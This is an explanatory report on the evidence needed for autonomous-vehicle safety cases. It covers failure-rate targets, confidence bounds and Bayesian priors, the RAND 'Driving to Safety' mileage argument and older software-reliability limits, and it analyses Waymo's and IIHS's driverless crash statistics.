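# Evidence for the safety of autonomous systems: field statistics, test campaigns, expert judgement and simulation

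## What must a safety case show, and what counts as evidence?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and medical industries already write them, and they are now coming into use for autonomous road vehicles, which take decisions without direct human control. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers must carry out virtual, track and real-world testing, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site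 that tracks vehicle regulation. In session notes on the same site from March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The regulator therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence supports its claim that the vehicle is safe.

That judgement is hardest for rare catastrophic failures, which cause death or worse and are seen rarely, if ever, before the decision to deploy.

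### A small example

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, begin with a top claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They then split it into a claim about operation inside the conditions the designers defined and a claim about what happens outside them. An invented case shows the pattern. Suppose a firm wants to run a driverless shuttle on a two-mile loop through a business park, in daylight, at no more than 20 miles an hour. Those limits make up the shuttle's operational design domain, the conditions for which the firm designed it. The safety case might look like this:

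- Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the loop.
  - Subclaim 1: within its limits, the shuttle copes with every hazardous situation it can meet. Evidence: a list of hazardous situations, track trials in which dummies step out in front of the shuttle, simulated variations on those trials, and 100,000 miles of driving on the loop without an injury.
  - Subclaim 2: when conditions go beyond the limits, for instance when fog comes down, the shuttle notices and stops safely. Evidence: trials in artificial fog, and a log of every stop the shuttle made because of the weather.

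Each step from evidence to claim needs a justification. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, call the statement that justifies a step a side claim. Subclaim 1 needs a demanding side claim, that the list of hazardous situations is complete. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a separate argument, with its own evidence, that the list is complete.

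Suppose a reviewer notices that every dummy in the track trials was the height of an adult, and that the business park has a nursery. The trial results are still true, but they no longer support subclaim 1, because the shuttle's sensors might detect a small child later than an adult. This doubt is an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to distrust the claim that does not show it to be false. A video of the shuttle failing to brake for a child would be a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. The firm can answer the undercutting defeater with new trials, but the rebutting defeater will probably force it to change the shuttle or claim less. Bloomfield and colleagues advise assessors to look for such doubts, if necessary by writing a counter-case to refute the claim.

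### How safe is safe enough?

"Acceptably safe" is too vague to test against evidence, so a safety case needs a measurable claim in its place. This is usually a maximum failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. The natural unit is miles for cars and flight hours for aircraft. For systems that sit idle until an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, the sensible unit is the demand, one occasion on which the system has to act. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) gives the form of such a claim as "the probability of failure on demand is less than X".

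The obvious benchmark for a driverless car is the human driver. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as reported in FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The national rate is therefore about one death per 100 million miles, but it averages over very different kinds of driving, and the 2025 projections range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. It also counts deaths rather than crashes, so a crash that kills three people adds three. A fair human benchmark would be the crash rate of people driving on comparable roads, which is harder to obtain than a national average.

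Civil aviation uses a much smaller number. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, sorts failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane, and its average probability per flight hour must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less. The manufacturer calculates this average by taking the number of times it expects the condition to occur over the working life of every airplane of the type and dividing it by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

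The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that the design of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, and so asked that accidents from all such causes together stay below one per ten million hours. Checking this total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance, or one per billion flight hours.

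Knowing this makes the two targets easier to compare. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.3 million hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 300 times looser than the aviation figure for a single failure condition, yet only three times looser than the British allowance for all of them together. (Even this comparison sets single deaths beside accidents that can kill hundreds.)

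Engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion failure probability from the failure rates of parts rather than measuring it in flight. If three units fail independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight hour, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A shared power supply or design error would invalidate this calculation, so the FAA treats failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. No single failure may be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA also insists that calculated probabilities supplement engineering judgement, that they are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

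### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence for a claim about an autonomous system comes from four sources. Field statistics are counts of failures and exposure from real operation. A test campaign is a planned set of physical trials in which the tester chooses the conditions. Structured expert judgement is a documented procedure for eliciting, scoring and pooling experts' probability estimates. Simulation runs the system, or a model of it, in a computer-generated environment. These sources differ in who picks the situations, how real the system and its surroundings are, and what an assessor must assume to infer the claim from the observations.

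| Source | Who chooses the situations? | Does the real system run in the real world? | What must an assessor assume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field statistics | Nobody: traffic, weather and customers supply them | Yes | Future operation will resemble past operation, the system has not changed in ways that matter, and the records contain the failures |
| Test campaign | The tester | Yes, though often on a closed track with staged hazards | The trials include the situations that matter, and the system behaves in service as it did in the trial |
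| Structured expert judgement | Whoever writes the questions, and the experts who imagine the answers | No | Experts who did well on questions with known answers will also do well on this one |
| Simulation | The modeller, or a search program that the modeller sets up | No: the real software may run, but a computer generates its surroundings | The model is accurate wherever accuracy affects the failure, and the modeller knows how often each situation arises in reality |

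The second and last rows lead to a point that later causes a good deal of trouble. In 100,000 miles the shuttle may never meet a child running into the road. On a track it can meet fifty in a day, but the trials give no information about how often children run out in the business park. For that an assessor needs the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in real use. The failure rate combines the two:

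$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_i (\text{frequency of situation } i) \times (\text{chance of failure in situation } i)$$

If a child runs out once every 10,000 miles, and the shuttle fails to stop in one such case in 1,000, this situation contributes one failure per 10 million miles. Trials and simulation are good ways to estimate how often the shuttle fails to stop, but the estimate of how often children run out has to come from observing the world or from somebody's judgement.

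The sum also separates estimating a known hazard from finding an unknown one. Ten thousand more simulated encounters with children will make the estimate of one term more precise, but they won't reveal a term that is missing because nobody thought of the situation, such as a delivery robot that parks across the shuttle's path and confuses its sensors. Testers and modellers can widen the search by varying conditions at random, but only within the world they have set up. Only real operation exposes the system to situations nobody chose, which is a strong reason for the UN rules to require monitoring after deployment. The drawback is that a hazard may be discovered only when it causes an accident.

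A safety case needs expert judgement, although the UN summary does not list it among the kinds of testing. Someone has to decide that the hazard list is long enough, that next year's road conditions will resemble last year's, and that the simulated rain is realistic enough. The FAA describes engineering and operational judgement as the basis for any demonstration that an aircraft complies. Most of this judgement is informal, but structured judgement at least leaves a record, so others can check how well the experts did.

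### Chance, ignorance and belief

Suppose a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is one per 100 million miles, and crashes happen independently. Over the next 100 million miles, the fleet has a 37% chance of no fatal crashes, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. This variation is due to chance and would remain even if we knew the true rate. If that rate is average, a record of no fatal crashes over that distance is weak evidence that a fleet is better than average, because an average fleet would have the same record 37% of the time.

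In practice nobody knows the true rate. More miles reduce some of this ignorance about the system, but no amount of driving on last year's software will settle whether this year's update made the system worse. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues express doubt due to chance as a statistical confidence in the claim and record doubts about assumptions separately as defeaters, which then reduce that confidence. They acknowledge that how to calculate the reduction is still a research topic. Engineers often simply work on the defeaters until they judge that none is a significant source of doubt.

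One common statistical tool in a safety case is the confidence bound, a limit computed from data by a method that errs no more than a stated share of the time. After the shuttle has driven 100,000 miles without an injury crash, its 95% upper bound is about 3 injury crashes per 100,000 miles, because at that rate a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Doubling the injury-free miles halves the bound, so very low targets require very many miles. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this shuttle's rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, an assumption about how likely different rates were before the data came in.

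That ingredient is a prior belief, a probability assigned before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior belief, the probability after the evidence. Imagine an engineer who thinks the shuttle is equally likely to be good, with one injury crash per million miles, or poor, with one per 50,000. A good shuttle completes 100,000 miles without an injury crash 90% of the time, a poor one 14% of the time. After the clean record, the engineer's belief that the shuttle is good rises from 50% to

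$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.905}{0.5 \times 0.905 + 0.5 \times 0.135} \approx 87\%.$$

A more sceptical colleague who began at 10% ends at 43%. The two have seen the same mileage data but still disagree about whether the system should carry passengers. When failures are rare and data are limited, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an assessor is entitled to ask where the prior came from.

### What machine learning takes away

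According to the FAA's guidance, engineers traditionally found development errors by testing systems exhaustively and inspecting the design directly. Complex systems can't be tested exhaustively, so manufacturers may instead show that they wrote complete and correct requirements and then verified that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. This approach works only if someone can write the requirements down.

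A component that learned its behaviour from examples is hard to check against a specification. Nobody has a specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, and a neural network has no line of code that a reviewer could inspect to see how it recognises one. In their 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues describe perception algorithms as notoriously difficult to specify, let alone verify. They examined one substitute for a specification, a mathematical check that the network gives the same label to every image sufficiently close to a given image. However, the threshold for "sufficiently close" was arbitrary, and no one can list in advance all the images a vehicle will meet. Verification research has continued since then, but faster computers would not remove either weakness.

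Code inspection has a narrower use, which is to find faults in the ordinary software around the network. The same group analysed the source code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and unchecked operations that could load wrong but plausible-looking weights into the network. These faults could matter a great deal in a vehicle. But even with all of them repaired, the program could still overlook a child at the kerb, and an assessor has to run it and count the misses to learn how often that happens.

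## How much failure-free operation does a safety claim need?

The shuttle's 100,000 miles without an injury crash gave a 95% upper bound of about 3 injury crashes per 100,000 miles. The 3 comes from a short calculation. Suppose that failures arrive independently at a constant rate $r$ per mile, and cut a distance $t$ into $n$ short steps, each with a chance $rt/n$ of a failure. The chance of completing every step without a failure is $(1 - rt/n)^n$, which approaches a simple limit as the steps get shorter:

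$$P(\text{no failure in } t) = e^{-rt}$$

Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% bound of about $3/t$, because $e^{-3}$ is almost exactly 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $r$ therefore takes about $3/r$ of exposure without a failure. A different confidence level changes only the multiplier, to 4.6 for 99% or 0.7 for 50%.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND. Their human benchmark was the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles, which is almost the same as the projection for 2025. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the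 same fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take about two months.

For the aviation target of one failure per billion flight hours, the rule gives 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate them.

These figures are minimums, and a good system can easily fail to reach them. A fleet that matched the human death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of doing so, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance.

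### Records with failures in them

If one death occurs, the bound becomes the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more than one death. Solving $e^{-rt}(1 + rt) = 0.05$ gives $rt = 4.74$. Kalra and Paddock give the formula for any number of failures, and the distances below follow from applying it to the human death rate.

| Deaths in the record | Multiplier | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Years for 100 cars |
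|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 12.5 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 20 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 26 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 32 |

Each row assumes that the developer chose the distance before starting. A developer who plans for 275 million miles, sees a death and then continues to 435 million gets two chances to pass. A fleet that only matched human drivers would pass this extended test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

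It takes far more driving to prove a modest improvement on human drivers. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human driving would lead to about 54 deaths on average and the fleet's driving to about 43. The difference is 11 deaths, but the fleet's count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 (the square root of 43). For 95% confidence the difference has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which again comes to 11. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles $n$ puts this in general terms:

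$$n = \lambda_{\text{fleet}} \left( \frac{1.645 + z}{\lambda_{\text{human}} - \lambda_{\text{fleet}}} \right)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the death rate per mile, and $z$ depends on how sure the developer wants to be that a truly better fleet will pass. With $z = 0$, the formula gives 5 billion miles and an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% requires $z = 0.842$ and 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

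The figure of 275 million miles looks low by comparison only because it applies to a record without deaths. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have a 9% chance of none.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND used the bell curve to calculate its 5 billion miles, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is small for a 20% improvement, where an exact calculation gives a little over 6 billion miles, but large for a 90% improvement. In that case RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles even with the 80% chance of passing, a distance human drivers would cover without a death almost half the time. Young's method uses exact probabilities for records with up to ten fatal crashes, and finds that millions of miles are enough in California, China and the United States as a whole. But it tests whether the fleet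 is better than human drivers by any margin, so its results are more comparable to the 275 million miles than to the 5 billion.

RAND's estimates of the miles needed are too low in one respect, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known. As they point out, one year's count is only an estimate and the rate changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

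### The general limit: two papers from 1993

Two papers had already made RAND's argument for software in 1993. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the RAND report mentioned neither.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that a program controlling an aircraft, or another machine on which lives depend, can have a failure rate because its inputs come from an unpredictable world. This holds even though the program doesn't wear out and always does the same thing given the same input in the same state. A flight control program may run ten times a second on fresh data, and if each input has the same small chance of exposing a design fault, the failures follow the same exponential law as before.

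They considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, a target ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. If the system just met this target, the average wait for a single failure would be about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that ends at the first failure, with a pass mark set to wrongly reject only 5% of systems that meet the target, would still pass a system with ten times the allowed failure rate more than half the time. Waiting for a third failure cuts this error to a few per cent at most, but makes the test three times as long.

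Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the long test. One was to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing a few bugs had cut a small program's chance of failing on a given input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

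The other was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But nobody can confirm by testing that the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. If they really failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure, and the tester would believe the system to be hundreds of times safer than it was. Butler and Finelli also cite evidence against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

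Systems that act rarely can be an exception, because a tester may be able to run inputs much faster than they arrive in use. If a program receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, a 1.3-year test could reach Butler and Finelli's target. They warn that slow systems usually need longer per input. A reactor shutdown system still benefits, because its exposure is counted in demands, the occasions when it must act. A claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 successful demands, which may be feasible on a test rig. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines allowed no claim better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

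Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayes' rule to ask what a clean record implies about the future. They began with a deliberately vague prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a time $t_0$ without a failure, the posterior belief about the rate has the density $t_0 e^{-rt_0}$. The chance of surviving a further time $t$ is $e^{-rt}$ for each possible rate, so they averaged over the rates:

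$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-rt_0}\, e^{-rt}\, dr = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. To have a 95% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, it would need to have already run for 19,000 hours without failing. This is consistent with the $3/r$ rule, since the same posterior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$.

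Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the vague prior is unrealistic, because engineers do know something about a system before they test it. So they asked how confident an engineer would have to be before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the engineer must already put that chance at 46%. The test raises it only to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the engineer's prior belief.

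They looked for other grounds for such strong prior confidence and found only weak ones. If a development method has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, although later writers often credited it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They argued that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They found that the basic message still held after twenty years, while some targets had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability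 of one in 10 million demands, and the system proposed for a newer British reactor needed one in a billion.

### When the assumptions are false

All these results assume that the system and its conditions stay the same, that failures are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. If an assumption is false, the calculated bound may be too low, which is dangerous, or too high, which wastes testing.

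A bound on the failure rate based on past operation assumes an unchanged system, but makers of driverless cars keep updating their software, so a long record usually covers several versions. Counting the older versions' miles makes the bound too low if the latest version is worse than they were, and too high if it is better. Chambers (2025) argues in the mailing-list discussion that changing one line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates any claim based on past operation. The blog Driverless Future gives a more optimistic view, because a developer can correct a fault in every car at once, so each failure tends to lead to a lower failure rate.

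Whether miles driven before a software update still count as evidence depends on the quality of the corrections. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be another long run without failure. It is safest to count only the miles driven on the current version. If those are a tenth of the total, the upper bound on the failure rate is ten times higher. This may be too strict for a small update. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, slides from a 2021 talk, Strigini calls it crazy to treat an upgraded car as if it had no experience. Statisticians can give the old miles some weight, but only if someone states how likely the upgrade is to have been an improvement.

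**Unchanged conditions.** A record from easy conditions makes the bound too low for harder ones, and a record from hard conditions makes it too high for easier ones. According to Driverless Future, American interstate highways accounted for about a quarter of vehicle miles in 2015 but only about 12% of fatal accidents, so their rate per mile was roughly half the national average. A fleet that drove only on interstates, and no more safely than the people around it, would look about twice as safe as the average driver. Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list discussion, warns that companies have an incentive to choose such flattering comparisons. Conditions also change over time, even on the same roads.

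**Independent failures.** Crashes may come in clusters, for instance because one faulty update reaches every car in the same week. Suppose they come in batches of ten, so that batches arrive at a rate of $r/10$ and the long-run average crash rate is still $r$. The chance of driving a distance of $3/r$ without a crash is then 74%, compared with 5% if crashes are independent. The fleet would need to drive $30/r$ without a crash to justify the same 95% confidence, so the simple bound is too low. Clustering matters less if the claim concerns only the time to the first failure, which is the case Littlewood and Strigini analysed.

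**Every failure must be noticed.** If only half of the failures are recorded, the fleet needs twice as much operation without a recorded failure to support the same claim. Lesser failures are easier to miss than fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that police reports omit about a quarter of injuries on American roads. This gap puts driverless cars at a disadvantage when a company reports every injury, because the figures for human drivers leave some out.

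Test records can also miss failures. In test driving, a trained operator usually takes over before a crash, and the developer must then work out what the car would have done alone. If the developer wrongly concludes that the car would have coped, a failure goes unrecorded. In computer tests, an automatic check known as a test oracle judges whether each output was correct, and a billion runs may produce no reported failure only because the oracle cannot detect one. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the oracle and the test equipment then limit the safety claim these tests can support.

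### Objections to RAND's calculation

RAND's figures leave out everything a developer knows about a car before it starts to drive. Strigini makes this criticism in his 2021 slides and shows that 90% prior confidence in a stricter target cuts the required miles to about a quarter of RAND's figure, while 10% prior confidence raises them above it. On the mailing list, Strigini (2025) still defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is miles without an accident, even though no real developer is in that position. He also thinks it useful to check a claim under the most favourable assumptions, because people still claim great safety on far too little evidence. In the RAND report, Kalra and Paddock limited their conclusion to test driving alone and recommended supplementing it with simulation and other methods.

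Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because deaths in the same crash are not independent events and their number depends on much besides the driver. The objection is correct, but it makes the requirement slightly stricter. Using the 32,166 fatal crashes of 2015 instead of that year's 35,091 deaths gives a human rate of 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which means the vehicles must drive 291 million miles without a fatal crash.

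The blog's more important argument is that a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so a developer can learn a good deal from a few million miles. This is plausible, and is the best reason to collect injury and damage statistics early. But the ratio of minor to fatal crashes comes from human driving, and the blog acknowledges that it will be different for driverless cars. For example, a car could brake perfectly in town traffic and still fail to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed. Until a fleet has driven far enough for developers to measure its own ratio, the inference from minor crashes to deaths rests on judgement.

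A low overall rate of harm also does not show that a car is acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that total harm can fall while some of the risk moves from one group of people to another. A fleet might protect its passengers very well but hit more pedestrians than human drivers do, and 275 million miles without a death would be too short a record to rule that out.

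Jones (2025), also on the mailing list, asks why RAND assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. RAND had calculated that this fleet would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the human death rate to within 20%. Jones calls the 400 years silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and the same cars would cover 275 million miles in under six months. Strigini (2025) replies that RAND was asking how a developer could justify mass operation before it begins, and that a small test fleet is a reasonable assumption for that question. If 100,000 driverless cars are already on public roads, somebody has allowed them there on other evidence, and their mileage can only be used to check that decision afterwards.

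## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes the fullest record of driving with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (55 fewer) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer). The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault.

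The crash counts can be calculated from the percentages and the differences. Before rounding, the reduction in serious crashes is 94.82%. If that is 55 fewer crashes, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives about 183 for Waymo's cars and 1,024 for human drivers.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Serious crashes recorded | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
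|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 10 | 1 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 4 | 0 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 2 | 0 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | −82% |

Three is a small count, so chance could have changed it considerably. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, they follow the Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval for the average count runs from 0.62 to 8.8. A fleet averaging 0.62 crashes would have three or more only 2.5% of the time, and one averaging 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by the 58 crashes expected at the human benchmark rate puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the benchmark, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

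The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it marks a case as unknown until it obtains that report. But even six serious crashes would leave a reduction of 90%, so chance is a minor concern for this result, and the fairness of the benchmark matters much more.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA has required driverless-car operators to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. The two sources differ in where the driving happened, which crashes they include and what they count, and Waymo adjusts for all three differences.

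To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo first restricts the human data to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

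The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and under-reporting may vary between cities. Waymo applies no correction to serious crashes, so any that went unreported make human drivers look safer than they were.

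Finally, Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits a human driver after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

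Police records leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact. This treats human-driven and driverless cars alike, but a car of either kind can provoke a collision between two others without appearing in the comparison.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body that American car insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) accounted for under-reporting by removing the driverless crashes that a person would probably not have reported, rather than by adjusting the human count.

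Researchers began with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on the side. They kept the 80 crashes where the answer was "yes" and the 79 where it was "maybe". Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

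Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The result depends heavily on the sorting. Before sorting, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 clear cases would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. One check suggests that the authors sorted sensibly and leaned towards caution: the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. The sorting matters less for injury crashes, where the reduction was 81%, although that figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

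| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes and is almost uninformative, since the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13. In San Francisco, the reduction could be between 4% and 58%.

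In San Francisco, the human crash rate also depends heavily on the area chosen. Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, but Teoh and colleagues took their human rate from the whole urban region, including Oakland. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about 1.4 times the rate in the IIHS data, and the correction for under-reporting explains the difference. In San Francisco, the benchmark is 5.2 times the IIHS rate. The correction leaves a factor of about 3.6, most of which probably comes from comparing dense city streets with an entire region.

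This matters because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo's narrower area better matches where its cars drove. But even if Waymo's San Francisco benchmark were 3.6 times too high, the overall reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 91%.

### Why the record does not settle deaths

At RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would bring 2.96 deaths on average. A fleet that only matched human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. In an update on its safety record, Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to pass the required 275 million within days. A single death, however, would raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

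Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes as serious crashes, so its data does not show whether any of the three serious crashes on record was fatal.

RAND's rate is a national average of deaths, while the IIHS data allow a closer, local comparison. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

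At the human rate, 6 fatal crashes would be expected over the same mileage. If the driverless cars had none, the 95% upper bound on their fatal crash rate would be half the human rate. With one fatal crash the bound would be 79% of the human rate, and with two it would be 105%. The mileage is therefore enough to put the upper bound below the human rate if the cars have been in no more than one fatal crash.

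A fleet much safer than human drivers could still miss that mark. If its true rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 20% chance of having at most one fatal crash over this distance. If its rate were 80% lower than the human rate, the chance would be 66%. Waymo's policy is to publish a comparison only once calculations like these indicate that it has enough miles. This also stops it from announcing a result the first time the numbers happen to look good.

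The local benchmark may also be too high. About a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, where a crash is more likely to be fatal, and none of Waymo's did. If the right benchmark were half as high, the expected number of fatal crashes would be 3, and the conclusion would be the same as with RAND's rate.

The large reduction in serious crashes also does not establish a similar reduction in deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have 58 serious crashes, about 6 of them fatal. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, the reduction in serious crashes would still be 95%, but the reduction in fatal crashes would be only 50%.

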